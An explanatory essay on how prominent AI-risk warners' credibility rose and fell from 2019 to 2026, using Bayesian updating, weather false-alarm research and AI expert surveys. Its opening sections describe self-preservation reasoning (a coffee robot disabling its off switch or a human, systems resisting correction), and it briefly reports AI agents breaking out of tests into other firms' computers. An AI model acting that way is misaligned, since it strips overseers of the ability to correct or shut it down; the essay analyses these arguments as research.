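# How prominent AI risk warners gained and lost credibility, 2019 to 2026

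## Who are the independent warners, and where did each stand in 2019?

Some scientists and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. The idea is decades old, but governments began to give it sustained attention only in the 2020s. Four of its best-known advocates outside the AI companies are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's systems; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who has worked on the problem since the early 2000s. Each is an independent warner, meaning someone who publicly warns of catastrophic AI risk while not working for a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Journalists, politicians and other researchers have treated the four very differently. In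 2019, two of them were not yet giving this warning.

### The concern they share

In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, Russell gave the example of a household robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. A sufficiently intelligent robot will work out that it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, and possibly to act against anyone who might reach for it. The robot would have this reason even if nobody had programmed a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with almost any task.

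Very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) builds the full argument for existential risk around this idea. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, it will probably also seek to preserve itself, acquire resources, improve its abilities and keep its goal unchanged. It may then improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. When its makers notice that it is not doing what they meant, they will try to correct it, and it will resist because correction threatens its goal. They will lose that conflict if the system can by then plan and persuade much better than they can.

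These steps are not equally certain. Any programmer has encountered the first. The second assumes a machine that pursues a goal across many situations, unlike a program that only labels photographs. Rapid self-improvement is the most speculative. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, told Ford that he did not believe in it at all, because every physical process eventually runs into limits. But the argument does not depend on it. A system that became as capable through years of ordinary engineering would pose the same problem, though people would have more time to notice.

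### The four warners and three comparison cases

**Geoffrey Hinton** began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, when, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, neural networks were in disrepute. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units.) He stayed with them for forty years. In 2012 two of his students won a major image-recognition contest with almost half the error rate of the best other systems, and computer vision researchers changed their methods within about two years. He later worked for Google, which he left in 2023 because, as Fortune (2023) reported, he felt unable to discuss AI safety freely while employed there. He fears that machines will become more intelligent than people and, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, will learn to talk people out of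 switching them off. He argues largely by admitting ignorance. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that "nobody really knows what's going to happen" and that he was "just sounding the alarm".

**Yoshua Bengio** is a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder of the research institute Mila and, according to ACM ByteCast, the most cited scientist in computer science. Ford remarked to him in 2018 that he was the only key figure in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) still entirely in academia. Bengio now worries that human-level systems could improve themselves until they amount to a new and more intelligent species. According to the podcast Obsolete, he compares this risk to the way humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, mostly by accident. In 2023 he said he had spent weeks inviting people to convince him that he need not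 worry, and put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares quote the remark in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website.

**Stuart Russell**, a professor at Berkeley, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. By 2018, according to Ford, more than 1,300 colleges and universities in 118 countries were using it. Russell thinks the danger comes from how the field defines its task. Researchers build machines that optimise a fixed objective, and a powerful enough machine will achieve the objective they wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. He proposes that engineers instead build machines that try to serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine has a reason to accept being switched off, because a human reaching for the switch is evidence that it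 was about to do something unwanted. He told Ford that, in a simplified mathematical model, this incentive depends directly on the machine's uncertainty and disappears as the machine becomes sure that it knows the objective. Russell argues from proofs and everyday examples. He called his opponents "AI denialists" and had counted between 25 and 30 of their arguments, none of which, in his view, made sense.

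**Eliezer Yudkowsky** has no university degree. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, and he made his case mostly in long online essays and thought experiments. He believes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. He and Soares used that claim as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is the most confident of the four, but less certain than his reputation suggests. The book's website corrects Hinton for putting Yudkowsky's certainty at 99.999 percent. He and Soares also object to quoting a single probability of doom, because it mixes up how dangerous the technology is with how people will respond to it.

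Three others serve as comparisons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, has published forecasts with specific dates. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but Lambert, in a New Statesman profile of Hinton, placed LeCun on the opposite side of the debate over AI risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised the limitations of deep learning and pressed for regulation.

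### Credibility, standing and issue concern

Credibility is how far an audience treats a person's statement as a reason to believe it. It depends on whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject and is honest. Nobody can observe credibility directly. Its visible part is standing, which is the interviews, invitations, appointments or citations that a person receives from one audience. Both differ from issue concern, which is how seriously an audience takes AI risk, regardless of who describes it.

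Concern about AI risk is different from trust in a person who warns about it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in which 48 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. This is good evidence that many researchers were worried, but not that they trusted Yudkowsky or had heard of him. Rising concern can also bring every warner more invitations in the same year without making any of them more credible, so comparing how the same audience receives two warners is more informative than tracking one warner's rise.

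Interviews and profiles are signs of standing with the press because they show that an editor expected readers to be interested. In 2018 Ford noted that the public figures issuing the most dramatic warnings, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, were not AI experts, and newspapers quoted them anyway. An editor may also run a profile because its subject is strange, and a hostile profile can be as long as an admiring one.

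Among policymakers, the signs of credibility are testimony, briefings and appointments. Legislative committees often invite witnesses because they disagree, and a minister can accept a briefing without committing to anything. An appointment is stronger evidence because the government is publicly responsible for the choice. But officials may choose someone because he is a respected chair whom all sides can accept, without sharing his view of the danger.

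The evidence of a warner's credibility among researchers comes from surveys, citations and published replies. Surveys usually cover the risk and not the people who warn of it. Citations mostly reflect other work. Bengio's enormous count comes from research on how to make neural networks learn, so it does not measure what his colleagues think of his views on extinction. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe, much as an expert on cement need not know where a building's emergency exits should go. He aims the point at sceptics with distinguished technical careers, but it applies just as well to Hinton and Bengio. Published replies show that a critic thought a claim worth answering or mocking. Yampolskiy collects the terms that critics had used for concern about AI risk and for those who voiced it, including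 "crypto-religious", "alarmism" and "paranoid".

### Positions in 2019

The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun on 27 March 2019, for breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). The citation had nothing to do with AI's dangers. Hinton was then a vice president at Google, and LeCun worked for Facebook.

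Neither Hinton nor Bengio was warning of an AI takeover in 2019. Their clearest statements from around that time are in interviews Ford held between February and August 2018. Ford sent each person the edited text to revise, so these were considered answers. Hinton thought nuclear war and a lethal virus made by a disgruntled graduate student were much bigger threats to humanity than AI. "I think that's what people should be worried about, not ultra-intelligent systems," he said. He guessed that a machine would hold a convincing two-hour conversation in somewhere between 10 and 100 years, with only a very small chance of it before the end of the next decade. His explanation in 2023, as reported by MIT Sloan, was that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain.

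Bengio was more dismissive. Asked about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, he told Ford that he was not concerned and that such scenarios did not fit the way people build AI: "that is science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He was content for some people to study the question, but he feared that it drew attention from problems governments could act on. He took the same view of self-improving machines in an undated interview excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. Both men publicly raised other concerns about AI. Hinton wanted the world to treat autonomous weapons like chemical ones and was troubled by the manipulation of voters. Bengio campaigned against "killer robots" and called the use of AI to influence people dangerous for democracy.

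Russell had been warning about AI since 2014, when he published an article with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He was the only computer scientist of the four. His book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, explained the argument about fixed objectives to general readers. His warnings went against an old consensus in his own field. Yampolskiy quotes the report of a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose members were sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Russell's record as an AI researcher made him hard to dismiss as an outsider, but he had not persuaded the field.

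Yudkowsky had much less standing outside his own circle. MIRI's readers and donors came mainly from a small online community interested in rationality and the long-term future. Ford interviewed 23 people for his book. To cover the fear that machines might escape control, he went beyond computer science and interviewed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, but he did not include Yudkowsky. One author's selection is weak evidence, particularly as Ford was looking for prominent scientists and entrepreneurs, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's ideas being better known than he was.

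That autumn LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in Scientific American, "Don't Fear the Terminator", arguing that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed in the comments. Russell opened with a mathematical version of the coffee robot. Suppose the robot gets a reward *R* for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability *p* that a human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is (1 − *p*)*R*. If it first presses a button that disables the human, it gets *R*. Pressing the button is better by *pR*, which is more than zero however small *p* is, so the robot has a reason to disable the human without any hatred or lust for power.

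Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best solution, since they might retaliate. In the same notation, pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, and the robot presses only if *pR* is greater than *c*. Russell replied that he had described a particular problem and given its correct answer. He was right about his model, but it left out the penalty Zador had raised. Neither could say how large *c* would be for a machine more capable than the people opposing it, and the practical danger depends on that.

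LeCun objected that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared this to selling cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he argued, people could build a second machine to neutralise the first. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, once the side effects became clear. Russell used the same example against him, noting that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example partly supports both of them. Facebook could correct its system because the system did nothing to prevent it, but Russell's argument concerns machines that would act to prevent correction.

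Bengio mediated, suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. Bengio thought a solution was likely but not certain, and he also worried that some greedy or foolish person would release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build a safe one. He expected such machines to be a long way off and disliked the Terminator stories in the media as much as LeCun did, but he wrote that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". In his last comment, he observed that as companies and machines grow more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave society less time to react.

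## How should a warning's outcome change trust in the person who gave it?

Russell and LeCun could not settle their 2019 argument by experiment, because nobody had built the kind of machine they were arguing about. Audiences for these warnings cannot check the main claim either, so they look at how the warner's other statements turned out. Probability theory gives a rule for how much each result should change a listener's trust, and researchers have measured how real audiences depart from it.

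### The updating rule

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a warner is reliable. (This number and the others in the worked examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any of the four warners.) It is easier to work with odds, and 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7. When the listener learns how a prediction turned out, he asks how probable that result was if the warner is reliable and how probable it was if the warner is not. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

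posterior odds of reliability = prior odds of reliability × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a source a 30 percent chance of being reliable, and the source predicts that a machine will pass a named examination by next summer. If such predictions come true 60 percent of the time for reliable sources and 20 percent of the time for unreliable ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. The odds that the source is reliable then rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which raises trust from 30 to about 56 percent. If the machine doesn't pass by then, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and trust falls to about 18 percent.

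A vague prediction, such as that AI will keep improving, might come true 90 percent of the time for the reliable source and 80 percent for the unreliable one. Success then raises trust only to about 33 percent, because almost anyone would have been right. Failure lowers trust as much as before, because the reliable source is again half as likely to be wrong as the unreliable one (10 percent against 20 percent). Someone who makes only vague predictions will seldom be wrong, but he will never give a stranger much reason to believe him.

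A reliable warner can therefore distinguish himself by making specific predictions. With these numbers, a reliable source who makes one specific prediction ends up with 41 percent trust on average, compared with 31 percent if the prediction is vague. An unreliable source who makes the specific prediction falls to 25 percent on average. Because the listener does not know which kind of source he is dealing with, he should expect his trust to stay at 30 percent on average, so a warner gains from being specific only if he is more reliable than the audience supposes.

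When every warner predicted an event, such as a serious AI accident, it can raise concern about the issue without giving a reason to trust one warner more than another, because the event was equally likely on each warner's view (a likelihood ratio of 1).

### A missed date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to judge, because a careful forecaster gives a probability and the audience later sees only whether AGI arrived. Suppose a warner gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and a listener would put it at 5 percent if he disregarded the warner. If 2027 ends without AGI, that result had a probability of 80 percent if the warner is reliable and 95 percent if he is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, so the listener's trust falls from 30 to about 27 percent, even though the warner had said that AGI probably wouldn't arrive by then.

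Now suppose the audience took "AGI by 2027" to mean a 90 percent chance. If the warner is reliable, there was only a 10 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by then. The likelihood ratio is 10/95, so trust falls to about 4 percent.

| Illustrative prediction | Chance if the source is reliable | Chance if unreliable | Trust if it happens | Trust if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
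| Vague | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| AGI by the end of 2027, as stated | 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| The same forecast, heard as 90% | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% |

Trust starts at 30 percent in every row. In the last row the warner loses about 26 points, of which fewer than four come from the missed date and the rest from the mishearing. Some of that may be the warner's own fault, if he put the year in a headline and the probability in a footnote. Overstating confidence can also be tempting, because the audience that heard 90 percent would have raised its trust to 89 percent if AGI had arrived. Anyone who does so risks a large loss of trust for the chance of a large gain. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts include dates, is more exposed to this kind of mishearing than people who name no year.

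How much trust a warner loses also depends on what the listener expected. If he too had thought there was a 20 percent chance, he would learn nothing about the warner from the quiet year, since both made the same forecast. This matters when a whole field lowers its expectations together, as many people did in 2025. A warner who starts with more trust also has more left afterwards. Starting from 70 percent, the warner would lose about four points if the forecast was heard as stated, and would fall to 20 percent if it was misheard, which is still well above where the less trusted warner ended up.

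### Warnings without a date

Yudkowsky's central claim has no date. It is about what would happen if anyone built a superintelligence, and nobody has. Humanity is almost equally likely to survive another year whether he is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

If the danger could arrive at any time, a year without catastrophe should slightly lower trust in the warner. Suppose the chance of catastrophe each year is 1 percent if the warner is reliable and 0.1 percent if not. One quiet year takes trust from 30 to 29.8 percent, and ten quiet years take it to about 28. Two or three quiet years are therefore far too little evidence for a critic to say that the warnings have failed. But a defender who says that quiet years count for nothing is also wrong, especially if the warner's view implied a high chance of disaster in those particular years.

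If a warning of extinction comes true, nobody survives to give the warner credit. Anyone alive to judge the warning has seen only that humanity survived so far, which counts slightly against it, unless there have also been smaller events that the warner's argument gave reason to expect.

So audiences use substitutes, and the best of these is a nearer-term prediction that follows from the same argument. If someone says that machines will resist being switched off before they are strong enough to succeed, a laboratory can test part of that reasoning. A correct guess about when a machine will win a mathematics contest is weaker support. It may be strong evidence that a person knows how fast AI is moving but almost no evidence that they know whether AI will kill us, because someone can understand the pace of research and still be mistaken about what powerful systems would do. Newspapers tend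 to use the word "expert" without distinguishing between these two kinds of knowledge.

A warner's manner is a worse substitute, because an unreliable person can sound calm, modest or deeply troubled about as easily as a reliable one can. Yet in experiments and in betting and financial markets, people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If audiences for AI warnings do the same, they will give too much weight to a warner's manner and too little to a string of accurate forecasts.

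### What false alarms do to trust

Weather forecasters have long worried about the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings because earlier ones seemed false. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has raised the same problem about AI. Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because they are frequent and everyone soon finds out whether the tornado came.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression model to compare casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people and injured between 14 and 32 percent more. This is a large effect, and it is based on casualties rather than interviews. But false alarms were not randomly assigned,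 and regions whose storms are hard to forecast may differ from others in ways the model does not capture.

Loss of trust is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) surveyed residents of one region about the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings. People who thought the system made many errors trusted the agency less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. Residents' impressions of its accuracy only partly matched the agency's own records, because they depended on residents' knowledge and demographic characteristics as well as the warnings they had lived through.

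Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. They used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate had no correlation with the real rate in their county. People who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Other survey research has found that the real county rate does predict behaviour, so the question is open.

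These results are hard to reconcile. If residents do not know how often their local warnings are wrong, it is unclear how false alarms could make them careless and so cause more deaths. They might copy their neighbours' habits without ever estimating the false alarm rate, or the extra deaths might have another cause. For someone judging AI warners, the more useful finding is probably that people do not count false alarms accurately. A warner who has made no false predictions may still have a reputation for false alarms, because the audience remembers how alarming the warning sounded, not its exact wording.

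Repeated false alarms can stop people from evacuating. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency alarm kept sounding without cause. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site in the hills and waited, but eventually, he said, "nobody's coming up." One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. The siren had lost credibility with her, but she was still concerned about the danger.

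Researchers can control the number of false alarms in a laboratory experiment, but not in a survey. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company over a series of winter nights. Each night the player saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computerised aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which LeClerc varied between groups. He recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354. The full figures are in his dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014).

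| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Mean trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the players decided as they would have without advice. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as the fable suggests, though by less than half a point on a six-point scale, and compliance did not follow the same pattern. At the 40 percent threshold, the players said they trusted the aid most but took the least notice of it, perhaps because it had failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Even in a simple game, people's stated trust in a source can differ from how they use its advice.

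Half of the players also saw the probability of freezing beside the recommendation, and this helped more than cutting false alarms did. With the threshold at 20 percent, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved the players' decisions. It also raised trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although that difference was only marginally significant. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent without showing probabilities had no significant effect on any measure. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports a similar result from two experiments, in which people trusted tornado warnings with probabilities more than the standard warning area drawn on a map without them. This fits the arithmetic of the missed date, because a player who knows that the chance of freezing was 25 percent has no reason to feel deceived when the night stays mild.

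In another of LeClerc's experiments, the order of good and poor forecasts affected trust, which did not recover when the forecasts were poor at first and improved later. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference because the likelihood ratios have the same product either way. Audiences seem to give early errors extra weight, which would hurt anyone whose first famous prediction fails.

The game also shows that a warner with excellent judgement can have a long record of false alarms. At the game's prices, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20 percent, so even the aid with the best possible threshold was wrong in 64 percent of its recommendations. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, and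 nearly all justified warnings at that level will be false alarms. Sceptics can fairly reply that an audience would need thousands of such warnings to tell a good source from a bad one, and nobody will ever have thousands of warnings about extinction.

All of this evidence comes from settings where the danger is familiar and warnings are frequent. The students lost play money and learned the result of each decision within the session. AI warners, by contrast, make a few statements over many years about something that has never happened. The weather studies are therefore better evidence about how people treat repeated alarms in general than about how much trust any one scientist will lose.

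### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

A correct prediction raised trust in every worked example, but Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested the idea on the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of economists. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they took about 50 economists' predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average. The economists who best predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate than the others overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had six. His forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the rest, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

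Sung Won Sohn is their best example. He visited a company that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans, raised his forecasts of growth and inflation as a result, and topped the survey for 2005. In the two previous years he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the available information will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to a single striking fact will predict them often and will sometimes be right. Suppose that a careful forecaster makes one extreme prediction in every hundred forecasts and is right half the time, while a reckless one makes twenty and is right a tenth of the time. Per hundred forecasts, the reckless forecaster makes two correct extreme predictions and the careful one makes half of one on average. On these illustrative figures, the likelihood ratio for a correct extreme prediction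 is one quarter, so it should lower a listener's trust from 30 to about 10 percent. The earlier examples assumed that both kinds of source would make the prediction. When one kind is more likely to make it, the decision to make it is also evidence.

Public discussion makes the error worse because people check forecasts only after disasters, and a forecaster's best strategy is then always to predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a perfect forecaster, who knew everything that anyone could know in advance, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64), but among only the highest 5 percent of outcomes it was smaller (1.16 against 1.35).

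Sceptics could reasonably use Denrell and Fang's result against anyone who became famous for one surprising prediction about AI progress. The listener should then ask how many other surprising predictions that person made and how they turned out. But the result applies poorly to the AI warners' main warning, because no catastrophe has happened and so no one is receiving undeserved credit for predicting it. Denrell and Fang also measured ability as average accuracy over many forecasts, and most of the warners have made too few checkable forecasts to have such an average.

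The warning itself is also not always extreme in their sense, meaning far from the average forecast. Bengio's estimate is not far from what many machine-learning researchers said in the 2022 survey. Yudkowsky's near certainty of extinction is extreme, so the objection is stronger against him than against the other three. Hinton and Bengio are also unlikely to be habitual overreactors, because such people should have a history of alarming predictions, and in 2018 both men were telling Ford that people should worry about something else.

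## How did surprises in AI progress move the standing of all the warners?

AI surprised people several times in the eight years after Ford's interviews. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and each could do more than most people had expected. GPT-5 disappointed many of its users in August 2025. In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of tests and into other companies' computers. That September a young researcher's resignation message drew more than 100 million views. These events raised or lowered the standing of all the warners together, so any explanation of why Hinton fared better than Yudkowsky must first account for the changes they shared.

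Subtracting the same number of points from everyone would give the wrong answer, because a shared surprise moves warners by different amounts. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an incident is twice as likely if the warners' common argument is sound as if it is not, and a listener counts it in favour of everyone who makes that argument. A warner he trusted at 10 percent rises to 18, one at 30 percent rises to 46, and one at 70 percent rises to 82. The middle warner gains twice as many points as the least trusted one, though he did nothing to earn them. The odds double in all three cases, so comparing ratios is fairer. The same applies to interviews. If public interest triples demand, someone who gave 20 a year now gives 60 and someone who gave two now gives six, so the first still gives ten times as many as the second.

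### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016 with nearly the same questions each time. One question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers was a 50 percent chance by 2061. The 2022 survey, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, and its respondents forecast a 50 percent chance by 2059. That was only two years earlier than the 2016 forecast, even though GPT-3 had come out between the two surveys.

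The next survey, in October 2023, produced a much larger change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2024 paper on its results, reports that the 50 percent date of the 2,778 researchers surveyed was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. The date had moved by two years in the previous six, and it is hard to think of anything other than ChatGPT and GPT-4 that could have moved it by 13 in little more than one. They may not account for all of the change, since different people answered and other research had advanced too.

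The change in the forecasts deserves more confidence than the exact dates. In the same survey, the 50 percent date for machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so most of that 69-year gap must come from how people read the two questions.

Researchers did not become more afraid of the outcome as they moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts also asks them to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, and the median share for the worst outcome was 5 percent both before and after ChatGPT. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. ChatGPT apparently helped the warners' case by persuading many researchers that powerful AI would come sooner, though without persuading the typical researcher that it would be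 more dangerous.

| When AI Impacts asked | Researchers | Response rate | Outcome in the question | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose results appeared only in September 2026. The Czech news site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction, and that their mean answer was 18 percent. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field cannot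 agree on anything.

The last two surveys do not show that worry doubled, because the later question counts disempowerment as well as extinction and does not make people divide 100 percent among rival outcomes. Respondents answered the later survey eight months before GPT-5 and nineteen months before the agents' break-ins, but the results came out during the alarm of September 2026, which made them look like a reaction to it.

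Low response rates are a more serious weakness. At least half of those who answered in December 2024 gave a probability of 10 percent or more, but they were only about a twentieth of everyone AI Impacts had written to. The other researchers' views are unknown, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that year's response rate as 15 percent of 18,459 working addresses. It also found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which eases concern about bias by country or seniority but not by opinion. Newspapers seldom mentioned any of this. As Scientific American noted in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 all reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

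Researchers seemed much calmer when a British team asked what worried them most. Only 3 percent named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which reports these results, calls them a corrective to media hype. They correct the idea that researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but they don't contradict AI Impacts, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 percent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

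### What researchers know of the argument

If ChatGPT led researchers to bring their forecast dates forward, they may have been reacting to the technology and not to anything the warners wrote. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

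Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These respondents would support safety research and still think Yudkowsky exaggerates.

Few respondents knew the argument itself. In his summary, Field reports that 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. In his detailed results, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which would leave 37 percent who knew at least a little about it. These figures are inconsistent, but on either of them, most of the experts could not have explained the central step in the warners' case. Their concern about catastrophic risk therefore probably did not come from a close reading of Russell or Yudkowsky.

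Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such terms, and he suggests that better explanation would help. He may be right, but his data cannot establish this. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in his sample, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme, also differed so much from everyone else that a handful of them could produce much of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.3 for the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, against 2.9 for academics. They also knew less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally suggest that worried people study statistics.

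### Politicians and the press in 2023

Governments reacted to ChatGPT faster than researchers did. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and Britain held an international AI safety summit the following month. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of an MIT Technology Review article, credits the warners with helping to shape the Biden administration's policy.

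In 2023 the warners had still not won over American politicians. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that AI was then mostly "a story of astonishment" and says that talk of extinction stayed largely out of the Senate. Officials were willing to ask companies for safety tests, but few would say in public that the technology might kill everyone. It is also hard to tell how much of that year's attention was due to the warners and how much to GPT-4, which came out less than two months before Hinton left Google in May.

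Newspapers had mostly covered AI as business news. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reviews research on this coverage, most of it from before ChatGPT. A 2018 study at his institute, the Reuters Institute in Oxford, found that nearly 60 percent of British articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources reporters cited, almost twice the share of academia. Researchers in Canada found "very few critical voices", and a review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and mostly about economics.

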